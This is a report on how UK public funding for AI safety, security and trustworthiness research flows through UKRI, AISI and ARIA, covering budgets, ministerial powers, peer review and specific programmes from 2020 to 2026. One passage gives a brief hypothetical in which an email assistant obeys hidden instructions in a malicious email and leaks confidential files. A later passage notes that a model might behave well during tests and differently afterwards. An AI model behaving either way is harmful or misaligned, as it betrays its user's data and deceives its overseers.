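# UK public funding for AI safety, security and trustworthiness research through UK Research and Innovation, 2020 to 2026

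## How public money reaches AI researchers through UK Research and Innovation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the United Kingdom's largest public funder of research. It began in 2018, has a budget of about £9 billion a year, and supports work in every discipline, in universities, institutes and private firms. A small share of that money goes to artificial intelligence, and a smaller share to research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, protecting them from attack, and making them explainable, fair and accountable. British officials have variously called this work AI safety, AI security, and responsible or trustworthy AI. Two other public bodies fund it: the AI Security Institute (AISI), a part of government that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research.

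A series of decisions, starting in the Treasury, determines how much of this research is done and who does it. Ministers make the early decisions, and outside experts shape most of the later ones.

### From the Treasury to a research council

Every few years the Treasury holds a Spending Review, which fixes departments' budgets for several years. The relevant research and development (R&D) budget belongs to UKRI's sponsor department, the ministry that funds and oversees it. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026 and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST, or BIST in the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*).

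UKRI's guidance on its budget process lists twelve steps from the Spending Review onwards, many of them exchanges of advice. The Secretary of State makes the decisions, first dividing the R&D budget between UKRI and the department's other bodies, and then, after hearing from UKRI's board, dividing UKRI's share between its councils and main programmes. A delegation letter then sets out the conditions on which UKRI holds the money.

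UKRI has nine councils. Seven cover academic disciplines, and one of these, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), leads on AI. The other two are Research England, which supports English universities as institutions, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses.

DSIT had £13.9 billion to allocate for 2025-26 (DSIT, 2025). About 63% went to UKRI and another 20% to contributions to European Union programmes, mainly for research. ARIA received a little over 1% and AISI roughly 0.5%.

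| Recipient | 2025-26 allocation (£ million) |
|---|---|
| UKRI, total | 8,811 |
| – Research England | 2,359 |
| – Innovate UK | 948 |
| – Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | 640 |
| – Science and Technology Facilities Council | 618 |
| – Medical Research Council | 602 |
| – Natural Environment Research Council | 327 |
| – Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council | 326 |
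| – Economic and Social Research Council | 123 |
| – Arts and Humanities Research Council | 70 |
| – Budgets held across UKRI | 2,798 |
| ARIA | 184 |
| AISI | 66 |

The £640 million line understates what EPSRC pays out. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, put the council's grants in 2023-24 at £1,791 million. Much of the difference probably comes from budgets held across UKRI for doctoral training, infrastructure and strategic programmes. UKRI's own £8,811 million total includes the AI Research Resource, which provides computing power for AI research and which DSIT managed rather than UKRI.

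Nearly all of UKRI's budget for a year is already tied to a legal commitment, a published call or a ministerial announcement when the year begins, according to its *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Most project grants run for two to four years, and funding for institutes may run for five or longer. In February 2025 UKRI estimated that, if its budget rose by 2% a year, existing commitments would take up about 98% of it in 2025-26, 84% in 2026-27 and 74% in 2027-28. So if a minister makes AI safety a priority today, much of any new money will probably move two or three years later. UKRI told the auditors that adapting existing programmes to a new subject can be quicker than starting new ones.

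### What ministers may decide

UKRI is a non-departmental public body. The government funds it, and it answers to ministers through its sponsor department but is not part of that department. It has its own board, and its chief executive is personally responsible for safeguarding the public money it manages.

UKRI still has close ties to government. Under DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025), the Secretary of State appoints board members, approves UKRI's strategy and corporate plan, and can ask UKRI to manage extra programmes. In 2024-25 this extra work came to £1.5 billion of research and innovation for other departments and wider DSIT programmes, on top of UKRI's core budget. UKRI must also offer ministers a part in every significant funding announcement, so a press release may present a research council's grants as a government initiative.

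The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* provides the legal basis for this funding. Section 101 allows the Secretary of State to make grants to UKRI on any terms they consider appropriate, including terms that fix how much a particular council receives. Section 102 allows the Secretary of State to direct how UKRI allocates or spends those grants, and UKRI must comply. DSIT undertook to use this power proportionately, for example to address serious financial management problems, and to consult UKRI first.

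Ministers can also influence UKRI through letters and policy papers, without issuing formal directions. *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do*, published by the higher education site Wonkhe, concluded that a letter to UKRI from Michelle Donelan, a former science secretary, was not a direction under section 102. It also noted that the Act bars ministers from directing Research England by reference to particular programmes of research or the criteria on which universities appoint academic staff. The National Audit Office found at least 105 policy papers, from 13 departments between 2021 and 2024, that gave UKRI some role. It also found that nobody in government had ranked them or brought them together.

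The best-known restraint on ministers is section 103, which requires them to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct the seven disciplinary councils. Under this principle, a funder should decide on an individual project only after experts or others have assessed its "quality and likely impact", for instance by peer review. Ministers can still choose the subject and the amount of money.

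The Act requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle, so they must weigh it but may depart from it. The Act's definition covers what should happen before a decision but doesn't specify who makes it, so UKRI's paraphrase, that researchers themselves are the right people to decide, goes further than the Act. The principle does not apply to Innovate UK, and the Secretary of State still takes specific spending decisions when the sum exceeds UKRI's delegated limit or the policy implications are significant.

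Nothing in these sections would stop a minister from telling UKRI to spend £100 million on AI safety, but the minister would have a much weaker legal basis for telling EPSRC which laboratory should get the money.

### Five kinds of award

In an applicant-led grant, the researcher chooses the question. UKRI spent around £1 billion on this kind of curiosity-driven research in 2023-24 and did not try to influence its focus. UKRI says it provides 84% of public investment in curiosity-driven research, even without counting Research England's block grants. An applicant-led proposal on deception in language models, for example, may compete with proposals from very different fields, and nobody decides in advance how much AI safety research to fund.

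In a targeted call, the funder picks a subject, sets a budget and invites proposals. In 2023-24 about £300 million went to priorities that the research councils chose themselves. Another £500 million or so went through grants that UKRI administered for DSIT and other departments, and the departments chose the targets. Most large AI programmes are targeted calls, so this is the part of the system where a change of government policy shows most clearly.

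Block grants go to universities as institutions, and each university decides how to use its grant. Research England calculates the grants by a formula that reflects the volume and quality of each university's research. It distributed £2 billion of this quality-related funding in 2025-26, according to UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own arrangements for block grants. Officials call the combination of block grants and project grants "dual support", and the 2025-26 allocations kept the balance at 64p of block grant for every pound of project funding. Block grants may well pay part of the salary of a computer scientist who works on AI safety, but that money would not appear in any list of AI awards.

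Studentships fund doctoral training, covering the student's stipend and university fees. In 2024-25 UKRI put more than £500 million into new awards for around 4,700 studentships across engineering and the physical, biological and environmental sciences, or a little over £100,000 each. UKRI raised the minimum stipend by 8% for 2025-26 and by a further 4.6% for 2026-27. Its budget is rising more slowly than that, so its training budget will probably fund fewer doctorates.

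Business grants come from Innovate UK, which funds firms developing products, processes or services. An AI company that wants to build a testing tool would apply to it, often with a university as a partner.

These categories describe how money reaches people, and they do not exactly match UKRI's budget headings. Since April 2026, UKRI has budgeted under four headings, which it calls buckets. Its *2026 budget allocations* says that each field of interest to several councils, such as AI, will have a single programme across UKRI.

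### Reviewers, panels and the 80% rule

UKRI funded 22% of the applications it assessed in 2023-24. In 2025-26 it assessed 19,082 applications, down from 27,669 the previous year, and made 3,567 awards, down from 5,733. UKRI attributes the drop partly to pauses in some calls, a policy of committing less money upfront, and the changeover between Spending Reviews. The average award was £1.43 million. Such averages need to be read with care. For 2022-23, UKRI gives £1.19 million while the National Audit Office gives £0.5 million for grants won in competition, so the two must be counting different things.

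At EPSRC, expert reviewers first comment on a proposal in writing and the applicant replies. A panel then meets to rank the competing proposals. Most of its members come from the council's standing college of academics and industrialists, and about 30% have usually served on earlier panels. They judge proposals on research quality and national importance, and also consider the applicant's ability and the plans for managing the work. EPSRC's *Role of panel meetings in peer review* states that members represent the collective view of the reviewers, working from the comments and the applicant's answers. They do not review the proposals afresh. EPSRC's *Peer review panels* describes the result as a list in priority order, from which the final funding decision follows. The Arts and Humanities Research Council works in much the same way, and its panel's ranked list goes to the council as the panel's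 recommendation.

Funding decisions therefore depend heavily on who writes the first reviews. AI safety is a young field with few qualified reviewers, and they disagree about which problems matter. If they misread a proposal, the panel has limited ability to correct the mistake.

Innovate UK instead has independent assessors from business and academia score each proposal for technical and commercial merit, and a funders panel inside the agency makes the final choice. UKRI's *How we make decisions* explains that funders may also take a "portfolio" approach and spread awards across subject areas and types of research. A high-scoring proposal may therefore not be funded.

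A university that wins a grant still has to cover part of the cost. UKRI bases its funding on a project's full economic cost, which is the whole cost to the university, including overheads. Applicants show UKRI 100% of that figure and normally receive 80%. For example, if a project on testing language models had a full economic cost of £500,000, UKRI would pay £400,000 and the university would pay the other £100,000. EPSRC's *Costs you can apply for* requires universities to cover the remainder from their own resources for every grant. The usual rate for a university partner in a business-led project is also 80%, under Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for academics*.

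*Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) reports that universities actually recover only about 70% of the full cost on average, which would be £350,000 on the same project. One cause is that applicants ask for too little. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) describes teams that understate staff time on the form to look more competitive or to fit under a call's budget limit. If a team states a cost of £437,500 for a project that will cost £500,000, it receives 80% of the stated cost, or £350,000. Universities also sometimes volunteer extra contributions, which UKRI said in 2025 it does not expect by default.

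Winning a grant therefore usually costs a university money, and the announced award is normally at least a fifth less than the full cost of the research.

### Money that does not pass through UKRI

AISI is part of a government department, DSIT until July 2026 and the Cabinet Office since then. Civil servants spend its budget under ministers' authority, with no separate public body in between. The duty to have regard to the Haldane principle applies to grants and directions to UKRI, so it does not cover money that a department spends itself. AISI has run some of its grants with UKRI, but AISI chooses the subjects.

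AISI's budget of £66 million for 2025-26 is less than 1% the size of UKRI's £8,811 million. However, UKRI funds many fields, from medical trials to telescopes, while AISI spends its whole budget on one subject. It would be fairer to compare AISI's budget with UKRI's spending on AI safety alone, but the 2025-26 allocations do not list that figure.

ARIA is a non-departmental public body, separate from UKRI. Its purpose, under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), is to fund transformational scientific and technological research. It organises its funding around programme directors, who each publish a thesis about what should be possible and then fund teams to test it.

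One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, is the main publicly funded AI safety programme outside UKRI and AISI. It started in mid-2024, is due to finish at the end of 2027 and has £59 million, or about £17 million a year. That annual figure is roughly a quarter of AISI's allocation for 2025-26.

The programme's method is mathematical proof. Researchers first write a formal model of the setting in which an AI system will act, such as an electricity grid. They then write a specification of acceptable behaviour, for example an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. They also need a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the system meets the specification within the model. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search, which AI can do. Checking one takes far less computation, so a small, trusted piece of software can do it. The guarantee depends on the quality of the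 model and the specification, and the programme spends part of its money helping people write and audit them.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to put a "gatekeeper" between powerful AI and the world, so that a system could act in a critical setting only if it had a certificate. ARIA hoped a working demonstration would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only this way. ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. Nora Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the change: frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In late 2025, ARIA had already dropped a plan to spend £18 million on machine-learning work at a single non-profit organisation and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs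 instead.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026 stated the first reason more bluntly. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, and this had proved false. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, let the first-round projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity.

By December 2026 the programme was taking applications for cybersecurity projects on a rolling basis. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page describes a £20 million call for three to six teams, with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, while a central "red team" tries to break each system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October 2026 as a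 cut-off for proposals, and ARIA had not yet confirmed the dates of the next round. ARIA also runs Scaling Trust, a separate £49.8 million programme that builds tools for AI agents.

### Safety, security and trustworthiness

The three labels have distinct core meanings. AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or misuse. AI security research covers AI-related threats to people, infrastructure and the state, as well as attacks on AI systems. Responsible and trustworthy AI is UKRI's usual label for work on explainability, fairness, accountability, social effects and assurance (testing, auditing and certifying that a system does what its makers claim).

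Research on AI safety, security and trustworthiness overlaps heavily in practice. For example, an office assistant built on a language model might read a malicious email and follow hidden instructions in it to send confidential files to a stranger. A security researcher would study the attack. A safety researcher would ask why the model followed instructions that its user never gave. Someone in trustworthy AI might ask who is accountable for the leak and what audit would have caught the weakness. All three could propose much the same experiments. The overlap is not complete, since security research seldom covers bias in recruitment tools, and the theft of a model's weights is seldom considered a fairness problem.

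The official choice between "safety" and "security" reflects policy as well as the content of the work. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Two months later, DSIT said the institute's mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, a mission that would fit either name.

Safeguarded AI's label has changed more than once, while its budget has remained £59 million. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced two of the nine application projects as work on safety. In mid-2026 ARIA listed the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI". By December it appeared under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and its new money was going to cybersecurity. Someone adding up British public spending could put the programme under any of the three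 labels and cite ARIA in support. The work also changed, so the first label does not describe the later projects well.

Counting project by project is also difficult, because descriptions can be missing or poor and titles can mislead. Since 2024 UKRI has been able to sort its grants by theme with an algorithm that uses each award's title and description, but about 15% of grants have no full description on its system, and others have poor ones. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists both "SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs", an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents, and "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", a Birmingham project that is part of the same effort. A search for "safe" finds only the first. It would also find Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management, a project whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain. Whether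 that project counts as AI safety research depends on whether it is classified by the programme's purpose or by its own.

Applicants also adapt their wording, because UKRI encourages them to propose ideas that match the government's aims. A team with a settled research agenda therefore has good reason to write "trustworthy" in one year and "secure" in another. A rise in security awards after February 2025 could reflect new research, new titles on existing research, or both, and the totals alone don't show which.

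## 2020 to early 2024: responsible AI programmes, doctoral centres and research hubs

Between 2020 and early 2024, UKRI spent most of its dedicated funding for this field on programmes with "trustworthy" or "responsible" in their names. It also funded doctoral centres and research hubs across AI, a few of which specialise in safety or trustworthiness.

### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme began in 2020 with about £33 million. Autonomous systems are machines or programs, such as driverless cars and drones, that make decisions with little human control and may change their behaviour as they learn. UKRI's case for the programme, in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, was that society will benefit from such systems only if people trust them. They therefore have to work reliably and suit their legal, ethical and social setting.

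The University of Southampton's *Centre for trustworthy autonomous systems* distinguishes being "trustworthy in principle" from being trusted in practice. For example, a thoroughly tested delivery robot may still alarm pedestrians, and drivers may rely on a driver-assistance system far more than its record justifies.

Researchers proposed the idea for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme through an EPSRC scheme called Big Ideas, and EPSRC ran the programme. The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million UKRI fund for work that crossed disciplines or served the priorities of several government departments. TAS received about 4% of the total. No single council owned the fund, and councils reported that this made them less possessive about how they spent it, according to the *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), which UKRI commissioned from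 the consultancy Technopolis.

The programme had a central hub and several research "nodes", each of which studied one aspect of trustworthiness. Southampton ran the hub with the University of Nottingham and King's College London, and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, was its lead researcher. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* put the hub's share at £11.7 million, including £4 million for small starter projects, and each node's at £3 million. UKRI's announcement confirms the programme total but gives no breakdown.

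| TAS node | University | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

King's College London expected seven nodes, but UKRI launched six. In February 2021 UKRI opened a further call for up to four grants on responsibility for autonomous systems, and asked applicants to involve social scientists and researchers from the arts and humanities (UKRI, 2021). By King's figures, the hub and six nodes cost £29.7 million, which leaves roughly enough of the budget for one more node, so the responsibility grants probably replaced the seventh.

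There is some independent evidence of what TAS achieved. The Department for Transport used information from the TAS Hub in its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan, though it is hard to know how different the plan would have been without it. Technopolis found no evidence of wider social effects from any programme in the fund, beyond the use of findings in policy and practice. It had expected little by then, because such effects usually take two or three years to appear after a programme ends.

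The fund-wide figures look better, but they are weak evidence about TAS. Policy documents cite papers from the fund at 1.71 times the UK average, against 1.20 times for all UKRI-funded papers. However, other papers the same researchers published in the same period were cited at 1.51 times the average, so more than half of the gap seems to come from which researchers won funding. The figures also cover 34 programmes on subjects as varied as plant disease and space weather, and TAS was not one of the eight Technopolis examined as case studies.

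### Responsible AI UK

In June 2023 Chloe Smith, then the science and technology secretary, announced £54 million in AI grants. The government titled the announcement *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, but only about £33 million was for that purpose. Another £13 million went to projects that apply AI to climate goals, such as carbon capture and planting woodland, and £8 million went to two fellowships for leading AI researchers.

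Of the £33 million, £2 million paid for 42 business feasibility studies of tools for assessing AI systems, at under £50,000 per study. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, later announced a second phase. This phase supported 21 projects, according to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, so the average award rose to about £900,000.

The other £31 million went to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a consortium based at Southampton. Ramchurn became its chief executive, and Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, co-chair of its leadership team. The money came from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, which also backed quantum technologies and engineering biology. UKRI added £4 million in 2024, which probably explains why RAi UK has since reported funding of £35 million.

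Ramchurn wanted a broader view of trustworthy AI. He told The Engineer (*UKRI pledges £50m to develop 'trustworthy' AI*) that people tended to look at it very technically, testing it "in well-defined settings". RAi UK's teams combine computer scientists with lawyers, social scientists and artists, and many of its projects study AI in places where people already use it.

UKRI made one large award to the RAi UK consortium, which passes much of the money on by running competitions and funding teams at other universities. In effect, it works as a small research council for one subject. This lets specialists choose between proposals in their own field, which may suit a young field better than a general panel would. It also gives one group of academics a great deal of influence over what counts as responsible AI.

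The annual report from RAi UK (2025) describes five main kinds of project:

- Keystone projects are the largest, at about £3.5 million each, and bring several universities together on one theme.
- International partnerships pair British teams with research organisations abroad.
- Impact accelerators help to put existing research into practice.
- Cornerstone projects let RAi UK's own postdoctoral researchers lead work on emerging topics.
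- Satellite projects use extra money that UKRI added in 2024.

There are also smaller schemes for teaching materials, collaborations and academics who want to start companies.

Public Voices in AI, a satellite project, received £750,000 to study what the public thinks of AI and how developers could take more notice of those views. The team reviewed more than 300 studies and surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers. It also ran a fund that gave up to £195,000 to four projects run by or with under-represented groups, such as platform workers and asylum seekers. The money reached these projects from the Treasury through a government department, UKRI and a research project.

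### The keystone projects and their results

UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* called for consortia that would start by May 2024 and work for up to four years. RAi UK chose three and awarded them £10.5 million in total. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* combined this sum with £1.4 million for two satellite projects. The £10.5 million was part of the original £31 million, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

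Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies AI tools in policing and criminal justice. Many of these tools produce probabilities. A facial recognition system, for instance, estimates how closely two faces match. Police may pass that result to a prosecutor, who may pass it to a court, where a possible match might be presented without its uncertainty, as an identification.

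The team has worked on a checklist for police forces and a collection of mock-trial studies about how uncertain AI outputs affect legal proceedings. It has also given evidence to the Ministry of Justice, the College of Policing and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. RAi UK describes this as "exceptional policy influence". But giving evidence is a fairly modest measure of influence, and RAi UK does not report that any police force or court has changed its practice because of the project.

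AdSoLve, the second keystone project, deals with large language models in medicine and law. Its leader, Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, argued at the outset that organisations were adopting these models without thinking about the consequences. She pointed out that British judges may already use them to summarise cases. Her team is developing tests and criteria for deciding whether a model is fit for such work.

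AdSoLve has the most striking figures of the three. After a pilot in three NHS trusts, RAi UK reported 15% less demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI outputs. It gives no baseline, sample size or method for either figure. The first could mean that staff found 15% fewer biased results or that a bias score fell by 15%, which are quite different achievements. The second is good news only if the tools deserved more confidence. Readers can't rely much on either figure until the team publishes the details.

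The third keystone is Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), led by Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow. Its 31 researchers at seven universities aim to enable people with no training in AI to audit the systems that affect them. The team held three-hour workshops on health with 17 people, including patients and parents. They discussed what information they would need and how to measure harm, then commented on mock-ups. Another 96 people, who work in cultural heritage, took part in a separate series. Both groups preferred to record "events" rather than "harms", so that an audit could cover good outcomes as well as bad.

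PHAWM released the first version of its software in October 2025, with open code, and is studying whether its audits could help organisations show that they comply with AI regulation. Outsiders can try the software, so it is the easiest of the keystone results to check. It is less clear whether lay auditors will find problems that experts miss, which would be the main reason to use the software.

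These are RAi UK's own accounts of projects that were less than halfway through. By August 2025 its researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy in Researchfish, the system in which grant-holders log their results. They had also recorded £1.9 million of further funding, though RAi UK estimates the true figure is at least £3 million. These counts are good evidence that the programme was active, but much weaker evidence that it has made AI more responsible.

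### Bridging Responsible AI Divides

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) started its own programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), in October 2022. It is due to run until May 2029. Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh direct it, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

BRAID's founders thought that academics, companies, policymakers and regulators were working too separately on responsible AI, and that the arts and humanities had too small a role in it. According to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, one aim is a public conversation about a "positive humane vision for AI, not just harm reduction". This aim is much broader than AI safety as most safety researchers understand it. In August 2025, for example, BRAID exhibited seven artworks about AI at the Edinburgh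 festivals.

Edinburgh Innovations, the university's commercial arm, gives the programme's budget as £15.9 million. On its website, UKRI confirms £2.2 million of that for ten scoping projects and £7.6 million for a second phase. The scoping projects ran for six months from February 2024. Oswald, who also leads PROBabLE Futures, used hers to study the committee that reviews West Midlands Police's data projects. Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, used his to work on a tool that helps developers set out and justify claims about the ethics and trustworthiness of their systems.

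BRAID's fellowships place researchers with organisations that have a practical problem to solve. The first 17 fellows began in 2024 and shared £2.4 million, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. By October 2026 BRAID had awarded 25 fellowships. The partners include Microsoft, the BBC and Ofsted, which inspects schools in England.

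Another scheme supports policy and regulatory work in central government departments and agencies. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025) announced seven awards under the scheme, in partnership with BRAID. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government* says that the fellows work inside the departments. This is probably the most direct way for UKRI's research on responsible AI to reach the people who write the rules. A fellow can answer an official's question while a policy is still in draft, whereas a journal article may be published a year too late. However, departments may lose the fellow's expertise when the fellowship ends.

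BRAID has also funded larger "demonstrator" projects, which run for three years from January 2025 and test a responsible approach to AI in a particular setting. It has funded seven collaborations between British and American researchers as well.

The same people appear in several of these programmes. Ramchurn went from the TAS Hub to RAi UK. Calinescu, who led the TAS node on resilience, later led an RAi UK project. Judy Robertson of Edinburgh studied AI in schools for BRAID and then for RAi UK. Because of this overlap, teams can build on earlier work and already know their partners in government, but the number of separate awards makes the field look larger than it is.

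### Doctoral centres and research hubs

UKRI's biggest AI commitments of the period had a wider purpose than safety, security and trustworthiness research. In March 2023 the government announced £117 million for centres for doctoral training, which each recruit a group of PhD students every year and train them together. Ministers mentioned the same £117 million in June, and UKRI announced it again in October, on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, when it named the 12 winning centres.

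The competition was open to bids on the uses and implications of AI in any field. After panels met in April 2023, UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to submit full proposals, and a little over a third of them succeeded. UKRI agreed to pay 100% of the full economic cost, instead of its usual 80%. Partners promised another £110 million in cash and in kind, such as staff time or the use of equipment. Each centre admits a new group of students every year for five years, and the doctorates last four years. The first group started in 2024-25 and should graduate in about 2028, and the last should graduate in about 2032.

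The research hubs followed in February 2024, when EPSRC committed £80 million to nine of them, as UKRI reported in *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. Three work on the mathematics and computing behind AI, and six on AI for science, engineering and real-world data.

The table sorts all 21 by their titles and UKRI's short descriptions. "Partly" means that trustworthiness, or something close to it, is one of several aims.

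| Centre or hub | Lead university | Is safety, security or trustworthiness the main subject? |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctoral centres** | | |
| Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems | York | Yes |
| Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world Natural Language Processing | Edinburgh | Yes |
| Dependable and Deployable AI for Robotics | Heriot-Watt | Largely |
| Citizen-Centred AI | Northumbria | Partly |
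| AI for Digital Media Inclusion | Surrey | No |
| Practice-Oriented AI | Bristol | No |
| Decision Making for Complex Systems | Manchester | No |
| Sustainable Understandable Agri-food Systems | Lincoln | No |
| Digital Healthcare | Imperial College London | No |
| Biomedical Innovation | Edinburgh | No |
| AI for the Environment | Oxford | No |
| AI for Sustainability | Southampton | No |
| **Research hubs** | | |
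| National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Yes |
| AI Hub in Generative Models | University College London | Partly |
| Information Theory for Distributed AI | Bristol | Partly |
| Probabilistic AI | Lancaster | Partly |
| AI for Collective Intelligence | Bristol | No |
| Causality in Healthcare AI | Edinburgh | No |
| AI for Electronics | Edinburgh | No |
| AI for Chemistry | Liverpool and Imperial College London | No |
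| Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence | Oxford | No |

York's doctoral centre, which focuses on the lifelong safety assurance of AI systems, is the clearest case. Safety assurance means assembling evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It needs to be lifelong because the system, or the conditions it works in, may change after people start using it, and the original evidence may then no longer apply.

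Newcastle's hub does security research on "edge" AI, which runs close to where the data originates, such as on a sensor or a vehicle, instead of on a central server. The hub studies how cyberattacks and other disturbances affect these systems and how to make them more robust.

Some of the "partly" cases could be classified differently. Lancaster's hub develops ways for AI to measure its own uncertainty, and a system that can flag when it is likely to be wrong is easier to use safely. But the hub's subject is mathematics, and its methods would have many other uses.

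If each scheme's funding were split equally among its centres or hubs, the four marked "yes" or "largely" would account for about £38 million of the £197 million, or roughly a fifth. This is a rough guide, since the awards may differ in size, but it shows that counting the whole £197 million as spending on AI safety or trustworthiness would be misleading.

Alongside the hubs, EPSRC announced another £9 million for partnerships between British and American researchers. Some of this was for making AI safer and more trustworthy, and some was for using AI in science.

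### The 2021 strategy and the 2023 white paper

Two policy documents set the background to these awards. The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, was a ten-year plan to invest in AI research and skills, spread the benefits across the economy and govern the technology well. The March 2023 white paper on governance, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for workplaces, would apply five principles in their own areas. The principles covered safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways for people to challenge a decision.

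Of UKRI's programmes, BRAID is the most clearly linked to the strategy. UKRI says the programme acts on recommendations in UKRI's statement of opportunities in AI, which follows the strategy. TAS began in 2020, too early to have come from either document, and its money came from a fund that Theresa May's government had announced in 2017.

The white paper created a practical need for this kind of research. A regulator of medical devices or financial services would have to decide what "fairness" or "transparency" required of an AI system in its field, often with few AI specialists on staff. AdSoLve's tests for medical models could help with those decisions, as could the auditing tools from PHAWM, whose partners include the Information Commissioner's Office. BRAID's fellowship with Ofsted goes further by putting a researcher in direct contact with the regulator.

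The white paper may not have determined what UKRI funded. BRAID was already under way when it was published, and the government announced RAi UK less than three months later, which left little time to design and choose a programme of that size. More likely, officials and researchers had both seen AI for some years as a set of tools for use in particular sectors, and had expected the risks to differ between sectors.

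UKRI announced the hubs on the day the government published its response to the white paper consultation. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said the investment was "only possible" because of the government's pro-innovation approach. That approach left AI to existing regulators, and it is hard to see how this made it possible to fund, for example, a chemistry hub. The two announcements more likely shared a date because ministers have a right to take part in UKRI's significant announcements.

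### Present harms and advanced AI

There is a good case that UKRI's programmes concentrated on the harms of existing AI and neglected the risks of much more capable systems. The three keystone projects deal with biased tools, false information and the misuse of evidence in court. None of the TAS nodes, doctoral centres or hubs has misalignment or loss of control in its title, and none is specifically about whether AI could help someone build a weapon. The government had said in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of misaligned artificial general intelligence seriously, but very little in these programmes followed from that statement.

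Timing partly explains this. When UKRI planned TAS, well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, robots and driverless vehicles looked like the more urgent problem. The doctoral centres submitted their outline bids by April 2023, before the government had made advanced AI a central concern. Timing is a weaker explanation for the keystone projects. RAi UK chose them in response to the rapid progress of generative AI, but still picked problems in how people were using the technology.

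A better defence is that methods can carry over from one kind of system to another. For example, Calinescu's RAi UK project, DOMINOS, built tools for writing down the social, legal and ethical rules an autonomous agent should follow, and for finding conflicts between them. A care robot might have to respect a patient's privacy and also call for help after a fall, and its designers need to know in advance which rule comes first. Much the same problem arises when an advanced AI agent has to follow instructions from several people. Lars Kunze, an RAi UK enterprise fellow, is developing software that analyses records from autonomous systems, much as investigators use an aircraft's flight recorder. This could also be useful for more capable agents.

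These methods work best when engineers can say in advance what a system is for and what counts as a failure. People may use a general-purpose model for tasks its developers never considered, and a dangerous model might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Research on care robots is unlikely to solve these problems, although it may supply some of the tools.

RAi UK also had a part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of advanced AI by about 100 experts, for which Ramchurn was a senior adviser. This is weaker evidence than it looks because RAi UK gives his main focus as the sustainability of AI, which is only distantly related to misalignment or loss of control.

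The case for giving present harms priority is that they already affect people, researchers can measure them, and regulators have legal powers to act on the findings. A wrongful conviction based partly on a facial recognition match, for example, is a serious harm. On this view, the gap was in public funding as a whole, and UKRI's programmes were not the only way to fill it. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to work on advanced AI directly.

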